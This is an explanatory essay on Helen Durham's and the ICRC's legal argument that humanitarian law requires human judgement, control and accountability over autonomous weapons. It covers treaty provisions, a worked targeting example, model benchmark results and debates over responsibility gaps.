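# Helen Durham's argument that humanitarian law requires human judgement over the use of force

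## Helen Durham and her statements on autonomous weapons

Helen Durham is an Australian lawyer who, from 2014 to 2022, was the director in charge of legal and policy work at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). During those years, governments held formal talks on weapons that select and attack targets without further human involvement. Durham argued that people must keep control of, and responsibility for, decisions to use force in war. Her own statements on this were brief, and the longer legal reasoning is in documents that the ICRC issued as an institution while she held office. Readers can easily credit her with sentences that somebody else wrote or delivered.

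### The law, the ICRC and the weapons

International humanitarian law (IHL), also called the law of war, limits how armed forces and armed groups may fight. It protects people who are not fighting or no longer fighting, such as civilians, prisoners and the wounded, and it applies to both sides regardless of who started the war. Durham told LSJ, an Australian magazine for lawyers, that IHL is found in the 1949 Geneva Conventions and in treaties that restrict particular weapons, including landmines and blinding lasers. The central rules for anyone planning an attack are to aim only at military targets, to hold back if the expected civilian harm would be excessive, and to take precautions.

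The ICRC, founded in 1863 and based in Geneva, protects and assists people caught up in armed conflict. It also has a mandate to spread knowledge of IHL and to prepare the law's development, as it reminded governments in its *Statement at 76th United Nations General Assembly, First Committee General debate* (2021). That mandate is why a relief organisation takes positions on weapons. The ICRC cannot make law itself, so it has to persuade states to do so.

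In the same statement, the ICRC defined an autonomous weapon system as one that selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention after someone has activated or launched it. The user therefore does not choose, or even know, the specific target or the precise time and place of the strike, as the ICRC (2021) explained in a position paper. The definition does not depend on the user's distance from the target. A pilot who flies a drone from another continent, picks out a vehicle on the screen and fires has made the decision, whereas someone who switches on a launcher that will fire at any object with a certain radar signature has left part of the decision to the machine. The definition also does not require artificial intelligence (AI), since fairly simple sensors and software can be enough.

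Armed forces already use such weapons against missiles, radars and warships, according to the ICRC (2026), generally where there are no civilians and often with a person supervising. The ICRC worries that these conditions are loosening, with more kinds of targets and places, swarms, and AI in the targeting process.

### Durham's office and training

Durham left her post in June 2022 after two four-year terms, according to Melbourne Law School's *The right balance between courage and compassion*. She was the first woman and the first person from outside Switzerland to hold it. Her department included about 150 lawyers and 100 former military officers, along with diplomats and policy advisers. In interviews, she has variously put its total staff at 400 and 500. She also spoke for the ICRC at the UN Security Council, met ministers and military commanders, and led negotiations among states.

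Durham's doctorate was in IHL and international criminal law, the law under which courts try individuals for war crimes. In *Solving wicked humanitarian problems*, a 2025 Devpolicy Talks podcast interview, she recounted working with refugees from the former Yugoslavia in the 1990s to gather evidence of rape for the war crimes tribunal. This work led to her thesis on the prosecution of such crimes and the influence of civil society on legal change. She later took part in the 1998 negotiations for the International Criminal Court, advised the ICRC in the Pacific, and directed research at a centre for military law in Melbourne. Her thesis does not fully explain her view of autonomous weapons, but her early work helping a court establish individual guilt gives her an obvious reason to ask who is responsible for what a machine does.

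Durham was interested in new weapons before she moved to Geneva. In November 2013 she chaired a panel in Canberra on the legal, ethical and humanitarian implications of changing weapons technology, according to the ICRC's event notice, *Australia* (2013). On taking up the directorship, she told the South Sydney Herald, in *Law and peace*, that drones and nanotechnology were putting pressure on ideas about the laws of war. She was troubled by the "increasing disassociation between looking into the whites of people's eyes and killing". This concern about distance bears only loosely on autonomous weapons, because a drone pilot is far away but still decides. Her later published statements introduced the possibility that nobody makes the particular decision.

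### "Black magic, zombies and dragons"

On 17 June 2019 Durham closed a conference on current issues in armed conflict with a keynote, the Geneva Academy's *Black Magic, Zombies and Dragons* (2019). Noam Lubell, a professor of international law at the University of Essex, responded. Later that year Durham published her fullest text on the subject on the ICRC's law and policy blog, in a post with the same title as the keynote (the ICRC's *Black Magic*).

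The post is mainly a defence of IHL against the charge that it no longer works. The black magic comes from a minister in Papua New Guinea, who told Durham that the Red Cross emblem was like a charm that protects people who believe in it and protect it. She argues that the same is true of the law as a whole, because if lawyers publicise only the violations, people stop believing in the rules, and the rules lose some of their influence. The zombies are people whom governments label terrorists and then treat as unworthy of legal protection, which IHL does not allow. The dragons, in the last part, are new weapons, and only a few sentences there discuss autonomous weapons.

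Durham had been watching the final episodes of the television series *Game of Thrones*, in which dragon fire destroys a crowded city. She observes that the attack violates both the rule of distinction, which permits attacks only against combatants and military objectives, and the prohibition of unnecessary suffering. She writes that it made her think about "the power of new weapons and the degree of human control". Although the series is full of killing and torture, she reads the burning of the city as a tipping point for the characters.

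The comparison is weak as an argument about autonomy because a human is in control throughout the episode. A queen rides the dragon and chooses to burn the city after it has surrendered, massacring its people. The scene better illustrates a weapon whose effects are too wide for the place where it is used, a problem in IHL that predates computers. It also limits what anyone can claim for human control, which may enable a person to obey the law but does not make that person willing to.

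Durham writes in a blog post that international discussions are about limits on autonomy in weapons "so that humans retain control of – and responsibility for – decisions" to use force. Here she is describing what diplomats were doing, but a few lines later she endorses the aim. She writes that "we" advocate a human-centred approach to AI and that the ICRC continues to call for "internationally agreed limits to ensure human control over weapons" and over the use of force. The "we" is the ICRC, although the blog has a standing disclaimer that its posts are not ICRC policy unless marked as such. Durham seems to have been giving her employer's view under her own name, and to have agreed with it.

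Durham names three areas of concern: AI-enabled autonomous weapons, cyber and information warfare, and decision-making systems. She discusses cyber operations most. Cyber attacks have already affected electricity networks, medical facilities and nuclear plants, and she holds that IHL prohibits such attacks on civilian objects during armed conflict. She wants states to work out how the existing rules apply to cyber operations and then assess whether they need more specific ones, whereas she already asks for agreed limits on autonomous weapons. She says almost nothing more about decision-making systems. The term covers what specialists usually call decision-support systems, software that recommends targets or actions to a person who makes the formal decision but may have done little of the thinking behind it.

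Durham says AI in war should "augment – not replace – human judgment". Her wording follows that of the ICRC, and her post links to its June 2019 paper *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in armed conflict*, which has "a human-centred approach" in its subtitle. Her standard covers targeting software as well as weapons, but it does not settle how much judgement the human must exercise. If a program ranks a hundred targets and an officer approves them all within the hour, the program has formally replaced nobody. In its UN statement of October 2021, the ICRC used a stricter wording, that such tools should improve human decision-making and not "replace or weaken it", and "weaken" does cover the officer's hurried approval. The ICRC published that statement without naming a speaker, so the stricter wording cannot be attributed to Durham.

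In the post, Durham writes "human control" but never "meaningful human control", the phrase that campaigners and some states use for a sufficient degree of it. "Meaningful" is meant to exclude token control, such as that of a person who presses a button when a light comes on. Her phrase "degree of human control" suggests that she too saw control as a matter of degree, but she does not say how much is enough. The ICRC's president, Maurer (2021), came closer in *Autonomous weapon systems raise ethical concerns for society*, telling governments that humans must keep control in a way that is "meaningful and sufficient" for them to carry out their legal obligations.

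### Her other statements

Little else on autonomous weapons appears under her name. Her author page on the blog, the ICRC's *Helen Durham*, lists twelve posts, on subjects that include women in war, disability, counter-terrorism and nuclear weapons. The editors filed two of them, the dragons post and a piece on cyber operations, under new technologies. Her TEDxSydney talk, *The Limits of War*, argued more generally that basic human values can prevail even in the worst conflicts, according to TEDxSydney's *Helen Durham*. In October 2021 she gave the lecture that opened the Geneva Academy's year. The Academy's *Respect for International Humanitarian Law in the 21st Century* (2021) announced new technologies in warfare as one of several themes, along with climate, pandemics and urban fighting.

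People other than Durham usually presented the ICRC's position to specialists and states. Kathleen Lawand, the head of its arms unit, did so in a keynote in London in April 2016, which the ICRC summarised in *Autonomous weapons systems*. Véronique Christory, an ICRC arms control adviser in New York, delivered *Disarmament efforts essential to address humanitarian concerns of weapons technologies* to the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee. Peter Maurer, the ICRC's president, gave the December 2021 speech at a review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the UN treaty under which states have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014. Durham's department presumably contributed to some of these texts. They are good evidence of the position she worked within, but not of how she would have put it herself.

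Durham gave her most direct later account in the 2025 interview with Devpolicy Talks. She said she had worked with the ICRC's president on an appeal to diplomats for a new treaty on autonomous weapons. For ten years, she said, the ICRC had asked states to identify where in the chain of decisions humans should be involved, and no answer had satisfied it. The appeal is probably the one that the president, Maurer, made in *We must decide what role we want human beings to play*, a virtual briefing on the ICRC's new position. The ten years may be a round number, since Maurer counted eight years of CCW discussions at the end of 2021. Durham thought the treaty might take another ten years.

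Durham's position became firmer, along with the ICRC's. The "internationally agreed limits" of 2019 could have meant a political declaration, but by 2021 the ICRC wanted binding rules, including bans on some types of weapon. There is no sign that she has since moved away from this. Inspiring Tasmania's *The Future Battlefield* (2023), which announced her Red Cross Oration, lists AI among the changes that test the laws of war, but an announcement is weak evidence of whether her views had changed. The public record may also understate what she did, since she said in a 2025 interview that ICRC staff cannot talk about "a large amount" of their work.

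She does not expect every military power to join a treaty at once. In the same interview, she said of the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, which she had helped to promote, that smokers do not develop anti-smoking law. She thinks such a treaty is still worth having because it gives other states a norm to work towards and a place to apply pressure. If she is right, a treaty on autonomous weapons would be weaker without the major powers but not pointless.

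### The argument in four steps

Durham never set out her argument as a series of premises, so the version here is a reconstruction. The conclusion and the emphasis on responsibility come from her 2019 post. The first two steps are based on a statement in which the ICRC argued for limits on autonomous weapons. The reconstruction covers only the legal argument. Durham also mentions ethics, and the ICRC separately objects on ethical grounds to handing decisions about life and death to sensors and software.

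1. **The rules bind people.** Humans apply IHL and have the duty to respect it. A machine or a computer program has no legal duties, however sophisticated it is.
2. **Applying the rules takes judgement of the particular attack.** In the ICRC's account, those who plan, decide upon and carry out attacks must make certain judgements when they launch them. Durham's post has the phrase "human judgment" but not this legal explanation of it.
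3. **People must answer for violations.** This is the "responsibility for" in Durham's sentence about decisions to use force. She does not say there which person should answer, or before whom.
4. **So people must keep control of the weapon.** They must be able to foresee and limit what it does and, where needed, to stop it. The call for human control is Durham's own, but the step from the premises depends on a link that she leaves unstated: a person cannot judge an attack, or fairly answer for it, without being able to foresee and limit the weapon's effects.

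## Human judgement in distinction, proportionality and precautions

The second step of the argument is that applying the rules requires judgement about the particular attack. This depends on the wording of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The legal reasoning is the ICRC's rather than Durham's. Part of it dates from her years as director, and the fullest version appeared more than three years after she left.

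### The wording of the treaty

Article 48 requires the parties to a conflict to distinguish at all times between civilians and combatants, and between civilian objects and military objectives, and to direct operations only against military objectives. Article 52 limits military objectives, where objects are concerned, to those that contribute effectively to military action by their nature, location, purpose or use, and whose destruction offers a definite military advantage at the time. A tank nearly always qualifies, but a hotel that qualifies because troops are using it may stop qualifying when they leave.

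Article 51 prohibits attacks that may be expected to cause civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the military advantage anticipated. It gives no formula for weighing the two. Article 57 lists the precautions, many of which depend on what is "feasible", meaning practically possible in the circumstances.

| Rule | Words that call for an assessment | Who has the duty, in the text |
|---|---|---|
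| Distinction (Articles 48 and 52) | "effective contribution", "definite military advantage", "circumstances ruling at the time" | "the Parties to the conflict" in Article 48 |
| Proportionality (Articles 51 and 57) | "expected", "excessive", "anticipated" | Nobody specific in Article 51; "those who plan or decide upon an attack" in Article 57 |
| Precautions: verifying targets, choosing weapons and methods (Article 57) | "everything feasible", "all feasible precautions" | "those who plan or decide upon an attack" |
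| Precautions: cancelling or suspending an attack, warning civilians (Article 57) | "becomes apparent", "effective", "unless circumstances do not permit" | Nobody specific |

The ICRC relies heavily on the phrase "those who plan or decide", which covers only some of the duties. Its critics can point to the other entries in the right-hand column.

### The ICRC's reading

The premise that the law binds people, not machines, comes from the ICRC's *Towards limits on autonomy in weapon systems*, a statement to the CCW's expert group in April 2018. The ICRC also wanted governments to measure weapons by the degree of human control over them rather than their technical sophistication.

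The United States agrees that only people have legal duties. In *Human judgment and lethal decision-making in war* (2018), which the ICRC also carried on its blog, Paul Scharre of the American think tank CNAS quotes the Pentagon's Law of War Manual. According to the manual, the rules impose obligations on persons, and an inanimate object could not assume an obligation. But the Pentagon concludes that because the people who use a weapon are the ones who must comply, the law does not require the weapon itself to make legal determinations, even if it can select and engage targets.

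The agreed premise is not enough to establish the ICRC's conclusion, because a duty to ensure that something happens is not always a duty to do it oneself. The owner of a building must keep the lift safe, for example, but can do so partly with an automatic brake. The ICRC also needs to explain why legal judgement is different.

In its 2019 paper on AI, the ICRC asserted that combatants cannot transfer responsibility for these judgements to software. It explained why more fully in its October 2025 position paper, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*. It argued that states and armed groups are abstract entities, so the law takes effect only through people's decisions and actions. Machines may carry out technical tasks, but a person must determine whether an attack is lawful.

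In the 2026 edition, the ICRC also requires a person to assess whether the machine's processes are good enough for the attack to comply with humanitarian law. This allows automated sensing and calculation, provided that someone has judged whether to rely on them in the particular attack.

Because the user does not choose the particular strike, the ICRC holds that the user must judge before activating the weapon whether every possible strike would be lawful, whatever triggers it, throughout the area and period of use. The user must be satisfied that all of them would be. The ICRC treats each engagement of a person or object as an attack that begins when the user switches the weapon on, though it acknowledges that lawyers disagree about when an attack begins. The CCW's rules on mines provide a precedent, since several of them apply from the moment somebody lays the mine.

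### A worked example

Suppose that a drone flight at 13:50 shows eight enemy armoured vehicles and no civilians in an area of 20 square kilometres. At 14:00 a commander launches a weapon over the area. The weapon has no live link to anyone, and for the next hour it will strike anything that its sensors match to an armoured vehicle. At 14:40 ten civilian vehicles drive in from a nearby town, and several stop beside one of the armoured vehicles.

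**Distinction.** At launch the commander can judge that the eight vehicles are military objectives. Tanks and troop carriers are military by nature, and that is unlikely to change within the hour, which is why the ICRC considers them less risky targets than objects such as requisitioned trucks. The commander may also know the weapon's error rate from tests. Suppose it mistook a civilian vehicle for an armoured one 2% of the time. There are no civilian vehicles to mistake until 14:40, but after that there are ten. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false match is then 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. The commander could not learn from the tests how many cars would be on that road at that time, or know at 14:00 whether a crew would be trying to surrender at 14:50.

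The armoured vehicle beside the civilians is still a military objective, but a strike on it might now kill ten people. The proportionality rule concerns expected harm, so whether the launch broke it depends on what the commander could foresee at 14:00. If nothing suggested that civilians would come, the launch may have been lawful even though ten people died. If the commander's own side had told the town to evacuate by 14:30, the convoy was foreseeable.

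Suppose the commander put the chance of its arrival at 30%, and the chance of a strike beside it, if it came, at 50%. The average toll would be 0.3 × 0.5 × 10, or 1.5 deaths. The Protocol does not specify this calculation, and the ICRC's test is stricter because every possible strike has to comply. Harmless strikes before 14:40 cannot offset an unlawful one afterwards. The ICRC allows more flexibility about military advantage. If the eight vehicles form one unit preparing an assault, the commander may assess the advantage of each strike in light of the whole attack, but unrelated vehicles need separate assessments. Even with these figures, someone has to decide whether ten deaths would be excessive for a strike on one vehicle.

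**Precautions.** At 14:00 the commander could study the latest images, ask about the road, and consider a shorter window or another weapon. The ICRC thinks the rules may require the commander to use a remotely piloted drone if one was available and its operator could have seen the convoy and held fire. The autonomous weapon's lack of a link would not excuse failing to take a precaution that another weapon made feasible.

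At 14:40 the duty to cancel or suspend the attack applies only if it "becomes apparent" that the attack would be unlawful, and without a link nobody can see that. The ICRC holds that instructions issued in advance are not sufficient precautions on their own, and that a technical feature such as automatic deactivation does not satisfy the duty by itself. A forty-minute window would have avoided the problem, and the ICRC's proposed limits on area, duration and targets follow from cases like this one.

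### Two claims about machines and judgement

The ICRC claims that machines cannot make the judgements that distinction, proportionality and precautions require. It also claims that the law requires people to make these judgements, however capable machines become. These two claims need to be tested separately.

The ICRC supports the capability claim with good examples. A civilian who steals weapons from a base to sell them keeps legal protection from attack, while one who steals them to help the enemy loses it for as long as the participation lasts. To a sensor, a soldier putting down a rifle to surrender may look much like one about to shoulder it. The ICRC holds that no programmer can reduce such assessments to numbers in a target profile, the pattern of shape, heat or movement that triggers a strike. This is persuasive for a weapon that matches radar signatures, but less obviously true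 of a system that can interpret video, radio traffic and a written intelligence report together.

Better technology could prove the capability claim wrong, but the assignment claim depends on how the law is interpreted. The ICRC often treats the two as one claim, which makes its case look more secure against future technology than it is.

In *The human nature of international humanitarian law* (2018), a post on the ICRC's blog, the American law professor Eric Talbot Jensen asked whether the law is meant to provide the "best protections possible" or the best "humanly possible". Under the first standard, a machine that spares more civilians applies the law better, even though no human made the decision. Under the second, a human must decide even if human error kills more civilians. Jensen complained, fairly, that sceptics of the technology often leave this question unanswered.

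### Tests of AI systems in 2025 and 2026

In a recent test relevant to the capability claim, *WARBENCH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave nine language models 136 scenarios drawn from real conflicts since 1945, with names removed. The scenarios contained legal dilemmas involving human shields, heritage sites and infrastructure used by both civilians and the military. Experts in military law annotated each scenario. A model's compliance score is the share of legally constrained choices in which it recommended a lawful action.

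Claude Opus 4.6 scored 92.0%, GPT-5.4 Pro 88.5%, and a small model 31.0%. Disproportionate force accounted for 38% of violations, the largest share, though this may partly reflect how often the scenarios raised the issue. Performance fell sharply when the researchers compressed models to run on limited hardware or removed information from the scenarios. Models committed fewer violations when made to reason explicitly before answering.

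These results make it hard to defend a flat statement that machines cannot make such judgements. But a weapon has to find the relevant facts, which a written scenario already contains. A weapon that has lost its communications may also have to run a small, compressed model on board, and such models had the worst results.

Diller, Barnes and colleagues (2026), in *REBAR*, tested something closer to a weapon, a simulated quadcopter searching for military assets such as a mobile radar. They varied conditions such as weather and the number of bystanders, and scored each behaviour by the difficulty of the conditions in which the drone managed it. The drone detected and classified objects well but failed to reason about how an action would affect people nearby. The bar for detection was modest. In the researchers' example, a drone passes if it detects a vehicle in half of the camera frames that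 show it. In the worked example, such a system might find the armoured vehicle at 14:45 but take no account of the families beside it.

Proportionality is also harder to score. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) describes a test of language models in simulated conflicts that counts any strike on a purely civilian target as an apparent breach of distinction. For targets with both civilian and military uses, it records only how often a model chooses them, because such strikes may be lawful and each needs its own assessment. The computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian, quoted by Jensen in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict* (2020), sees a deeper problem in that a system learns from examples with precise labels, while the law's vague terms may be vague on purpose, to leave room for context and later challenge. Experts supplied the labels in WARBENCH,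 so a high score there means agreement with those experts.

None of these results affects the claim that humanitarian law assigns its duties to people. Even a model with a perfect score would have no legal duties, so the duties of the commander who launched it would not change.

### Whether the law assigns the judgement to people

Jensen argues that Article 57 does not require human judgement. He reads it as prescribing an analysis that must be completed, whether by a person or a machine, and a machine may one day do this as well as a person or better. IHL binds states and other parties to a conflict and regulates how they conduct attacks, but it does not assign each function in an attack to a human. Jensen cites Paul Ney, then the Pentagon's chief lawyer, who said in 2019 that human control can be useful for implementing the rules but should not be "an end in itself".

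Both sides can draw on the drafting history. When governments negotiated the Protocol in the 1970s, Switzerland objected that the phrase "those who plan or decide" might burden junior officers with responsibilities that belonged to their superiors. Several other delegations raised similar concerns about rank. The ICRC can argue that everyone present assumed a human decision-maker, while Jensen can reply that an assumption nobody had reason to question is not a rule.

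The ICRC also cites statements that states have endorsed since. In 2019 the CCW's expert group affirmed that human judgement is essential to ensure that the use of these weapons complies with international law, and 70 states made a similar statement at the UN in 2022. This only slightly weakens Jensen's claim that there is no consensus, because states can agree that judgement is essential while disagreeing about who must exercise it, when, and over what.

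The text of Article 57 seems to support a modest form of the claim that the law assigns these judgements to humans. It requires "those who plan or decide" to verify targets, choose weapons and refrain from disproportionate attacks, and that phrase refers to people, not weapons. This does not mean that they must make every assessment themselves, and commanders have never done so. They rely on analysts, lawyers, sensors and software that estimates blast damage.

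### Whether judgement at launch is enough

Scharre accepts that a human must judge the attack, but not that a human must approve every target. As he notes on the ICRC's blog, the Protocol defines attacks as "acts of violence", in the plural, so one attack may include many engagements. The person launching it needs enough information about the targets, weapon, surroundings and context to decide whether that attack is lawful. The attack must also have limits in time, space, targets and means, because the original decision may no longer be valid if too much time passes or circumstances change too much.

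Scharre and the ICRC both place the essential judgement before the weapon starts selecting targets, but Scharre's commander approves an attack as a whole, whereas the ICRC's must be satisfied about every strike that might occur within it. In the example, Scharre could accept the launch if the commander had good reason to expect an empty area for the hour. By 14:40 that judgement would be out of date on his account too, and nobody could renew it.

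With every weapon, some time passes between decision and impact. An artillery crew cannot recall a shell if a child runs into the field, but the shell lands within seconds or minutes, where the crew chose to aim it. The commander in the example has not chosen the time or place of the strike. Judgement at launch can therefore be enough when the user has good reason to think that nothing relevant will change before impact. That is plausible for a weapon that spends an hour over open sea, but much less so if it spends that hour beside a town.

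### Constant care

Article 57 also requires armed forces to take "constant care" to spare civilians in all military operations, not only attacks. Chris Jenks and Rain Liivoja, two specialists in military law, argued on the ICRC's blog (2018) that this covers functions such as navigation. Their example is a driverless supply truck, which must be able to avoid civilians and their property. If driverless trucks became less likely to hit civilians than remotely driven trucks, states that had driverless ones might be legally obliged to use them.

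Machines, then, can help satisfy a duty under IHL, and autonomy might even become the lawful choice. But Jenks and Liivoja are discussing driving, and they say such functions do not belong in the CCW's talks on weapons. The ICRC likewise excludes systems that are autonomous only in navigation. The duty of constant care also has no specified holder in the text, whereas those who plan or decide on an attack must verify the target and refrain from a disproportionate attack. The supply truck example therefore does not carry over directly to the choice of targets.

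### If machines are more accurate

Jenks went further in an interview with the ICRC, saying that people take too rosy a view of soldiers, who get tired, frightened and angry, and who shoot inaccurately under stress. He suggested that machines might discriminate better and cause fewer civilian deaths. He expects the legal question eventually to become whether failing to use an available autonomous weapon is unlawful. He also conceded that it was unclear whether anyone could build a system that would pass the legal review required of new weapons.

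Some evidence supports the low opinion of human performance. Heller (2023) argues that critics of autonomous weapons compare them with an idealised soldier who perceives accurately, reasons well and is immune to fear, and that decades of psychological research show no such person exists. CNA (2018), an American research organisation that studies military operations, attributed about half of the incidents in which US forces harmed civilians to misidentification. That figure covers only incidents in which civilians were harmed, so it does not give the rate at which soldiers misidentify people, which is needed to compare them with machines.

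Jenks's prediction also has a basis in the treaty, since Article 57 requires attackers to take all feasible precautions in choosing their weapons. If soldiers would mistake each of the ten civilian vehicles in the earlier example for a military target 5% of the time, and the machine would do so 2% of the time, the soldiers would wrongly strike 0.5 vehicles on average and the machine 0.2. If both options were available and otherwise equal, a commander would struggle to justify choosing the soldiers.

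The ICRC does not oppose new military technology as such, and accepts that greater precision can reduce civilian harm. Its best reply is that the 2% came from tests, and test results may not hold in war, where an enemy will try to hack, deceive and jam the weapon. It also argues that the duty to choose the less harmful weapon is instead a reason to prefer one that a person can stop. Both replies are sound but depend on the facts. If autonomous weapons proved more accurate in real combat, including against deception, the duty to take precautions would favour them in those conditions.

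The claim that the law assigns judgements about an attack to a person would still hold, but it would require less human judgement. The commander would still have to decide whether the weapon's record applied to the enemy, terrain and time of the particular attack, and whether the expected harm was acceptable. Article 57 assigns both judgements to a person. But a commander could make them once, before launch, and leave the selection of each target to the machine.

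## Accountability and the human decision-maker

In a 2019 post on the ICRC's blog, Durham endorsed the aim that humans keep "control of – and responsibility for" decisions to use force. Responsibility is a separate step from judgement, since one commander may judge an attack carefully and still kill ten civilians whom nobody could have expected, while another may check nothing and, by luck, hit only tanks. *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a 2022 study by Bo, Bruun and Boulanin for the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, likewise separates what the law requires people to do from the rules for holding them to account afterwards.

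Durham does not say whether she means legal or moral responsibility. The ICRC's 2019 paper on AI treats judgement as a legal question and moral responsibility as an ethical one. According to the ICRC's *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems*, moral responsibility requires a "sufficiently direct and close connection" between what the user intends and what the weapon does. In its 2025 legal paper, the ICRC holds that people remain accountable for judging whether their attacks are lawful, but it excludes the difficulty of holding them to account from the paper's scope. Detailed legal work on that difficulty therefore comes mainly from outside the ICRC.

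Writers also mean different things by a gap in responsibility. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), a paper on AI in crisis management, distinguishes four problems: that nobody can fairly be blamed, that nobody can explain the decision to others, that public bodies give citizens no explanation, and that nobody is aware, able or motivated enough to prevent the harm. Criminal courts deal mainly with blame, so a conviction may leave the other three unsolved.

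### The responsibility of the state

A state is responsible when conduct attributable to it breaches one of its international obligations. The UN's International Law Commission set out the standard statement of these rules in articles it adopted in 2001. The acts of soldiers and ministries count as the state's own, so a claimant need not identify the official who made the decisive mistake. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) adds that a strike remains attributable to the state even if it comes some time after the weapon was authorised, because whoever authorised it was acting as an organ of the state.

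It is less clear whether a strike that nobody chose is a breach. The general rules of state responsibility do not require fault, but the particular rule at issue may. Bo and colleagues report that the United States holds that unintended harm to civilians from an accident or malfunction "is not a violation of IHL as such". Switzerland holds that states remain responsible for unlawful acts by their autonomous weapons, including those caused by malfunction. The Swiss statement concerns acts that are already unlawful, so the two positions conflict less than they seem to. How careful the attacker must be remains unsettled. Some lawyers would ask what a reasonable commander would have done with the information available. Under that test, fault in the earlier example again depends on whether a reasonable commander could have foreseen the convoy.

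A state can also break the law before any strike, for example by failing to review a new weapon when a treaty requires it to, or by giving its forces no legal training. A state that buys a weapon from a private company without a required review therefore breaks the law itself, even if it is not responsible for the conduct of the company's engineers. It is normally responsible for their conduct only if they work under its instructions, direction or control.

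This route is weakly enforced. Other states rarely bring a claim over a missing review or poor training unless it has led to a more serious violation, and governments need not publish their reviews. *Democratic Accountability* notes that a state could assemble all the evidence that international law requires and disclose none of it at home.

### The person who launches the weapon

Criminal liability requires a guilty state of mind as well as a prohibited act. Additional Protocol I treats an unlawful attack on civilians as a war crime if someone commits it "wilfully" and it causes death or injury. The Rome Statute, which set up the International Criminal Court, covers "intentionally directing attacks" against civilians, even if nobody is hurt. Its Article 30 generally requires intent and knowledge. Under that article, people intend a consequence if they mean to cause it or are aware that it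 "will occur in the ordinary course of events".

The table applies these standards, as Bo and colleagues explain them, to an autonomous weapon that attacks civilians.

| State of mind of the person who launched it | Additional Protocol I | Rome Statute |
|---|---|---|
| Meant it to attack civilians, or was practically certain that it would | War crime, if death or injury follows | War crime |
| Foresaw the risk and took it without justification (recklessness) | Probably a war crime, though lawyers dispute this | Probably not, though lawyers dispute this too |
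| Should have foreseen the risk but did not (negligence) | Not a war crime | Not a war crime |
| Could not have foreseen it | No crime | No crime |

The first row usually does not apply when nobody chose to attack the civilians. In the earlier example, the commander's figures gave a 15% chance of a strike beside the convoy. A person who expects something to happen about one time in seven is not aware that it "will occur". For excessive incidental harm, both treaties also require knowledge that the attack will cause such harm, and the Rome Statute requires the harm to be "clearly" excessive.

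Failing to take precautions violates IHL but is not in itself a war crime. A commander can therefore break the law and kill civilians without committing an international crime, although negligence may be punished under national law or military discipline. This can happen with artillery too, but autonomous weapons probably make such cases more common because their users do not choose the particular strike.

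Liability for failing to stop the weapon is a further problem. The Protocol requires states to punish serious breaches that result from failing to act when there was a duty to act, but the negotiators of the Rome Statute could not agree on a general rule about omissions. Proof is also difficult because people tend to trust automated systems too much and monitor them too little, which may leave an operator honestly unaware of a risk.

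### Commanders and developers

Article 28 of the Rome Statute makes commanders liable for crimes by forces under their effective control if they knew or should have known about the crimes and failed to take reasonable measures to prevent or punish them. "Should have known" is a much lower standard than intent, so command responsibility seems like an obvious way to close the accountability gap.

Command responsibility works when a human subordinate deliberately misuses an autonomous weapon. But when the weapon strikes civilians whom nobody chose to attack, there may be no crime for the commander to have prevented, because a machine cannot form criminal intent. Some writers compare the weapon to a subordinate, but the Rome Statute covers only natural persons. *Democratic Accountability* adds that an attack at machine speed may give a commander no warning of the harm, and concludes that command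 responsibility "deepens rather than resolves" the accountability deficit.

Control is also a problem. Buchan and Tsagourias, legal scholars whom Bo and colleagues cite, think a commander has effective control of an autonomous weapon if constant monitoring makes it possible to correct the weapon or abort its mission. The commander in the earlier example had no link to the weapon after launch, so would fail this test. Buchan and Tsagourias would also call a commander negligent for ignoring a software update that made the weapon more accurate.

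Developers are harder still to convict. The most suitable charge is aiding and abetting, but the Rome Statute requires that the helper act "for the purpose of facilitating" the crime. An engineer who hoped the weapon would hit only tanks had no such purpose. Prosecutors would also have to connect the engineer's work to a particular armed conflict, perhaps years later, and show that it contributed substantially to the crime. Many teams may have worked on the software, and the armed forces may have changed its settings afterwards. Aiding and abetting best fits an engineer who knowingly helps adapt a weapon for unlawful attacks during a war.

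### The argument from the gap

The philosopher Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, asked who should be held responsible when an autonomous weapon commits what would normally be a war crime. He argued that the designers built the weapon to make choices they could not predict, the commander could not control those choices, and nobody can meaningfully punish a machine. As Schieman summarises the argument, the rules of just conduct in war require that someone can properly answer for unjustified killing, so no autonomous weapon could satisfy them.

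The argument depends on how autonomous the weapon is. Sparrow imagines a machine that acts for reasons of its own, but a missile that homes in on a radar signature does not do this, and its behaviour may be quite predictable. The first premise can also be challenged, because it could rule out any method of war that sometimes kills civilians without anyone being to blame.

Human Rights Watch (2015) made a more legal case, warning that programmers, manufacturers and military personnel could all escape liability for unlawful deaths. Harvard Law School, whose human rights clinic co-published the report, stressed that this would mean no deterrence of future crimes and no retribution for victims. Bonnie Docherty of the same clinic raised the opposite danger, that someone is blamed who does not deserve it. The International Bar Association's *Autonomous weapons* quotes her as saying that holding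 an operator responsible for the machine's actions could "be legally challenging and arguably unfair".

*Warfare* (2026) describes the fear that an accountability gap would encourage lawlessness, since criminal law cannot promote responsible use if nobody has a guilty mind. It suggests that the limits of existing systems may temper this fear. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) proves that accountability is impossible in groups of humans and AI agents under formally specified conditions. The theorem applies to a weapon only if the weapon and the people around it meet those conditions, so it cannot show that every autonomous weapon creates a gap. Armed forces may be able to avoid the conditions by limiting what they deploy.

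### Three replies

One reply is that the state remains responsible regardless of which weapon it uses. This is correct, but Sparrow's complaint was about the responsibility of individuals. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof builds on this reply by proposing "war torts", which would make states liable for harm done by autonomous weapons even when no individual had criminal intent. This could compensate victims without a search for a culprit, but it would not punish a reckless commander.

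Another option is to blame whoever deployed the weapon. *The Start Button Problem* (2025) argues that Sparrow's commander could choose whether to activate the weapon and could foresee that it might make errors, so moral blame is possible. Müller claims in *Autonomous Killer Robots Are Probably Good News* that such weapons would make it easier to hold people accountable for war crimes. Digital logs give this claim some support because they might help investigators trace decisions, but opaque software could make that harder.

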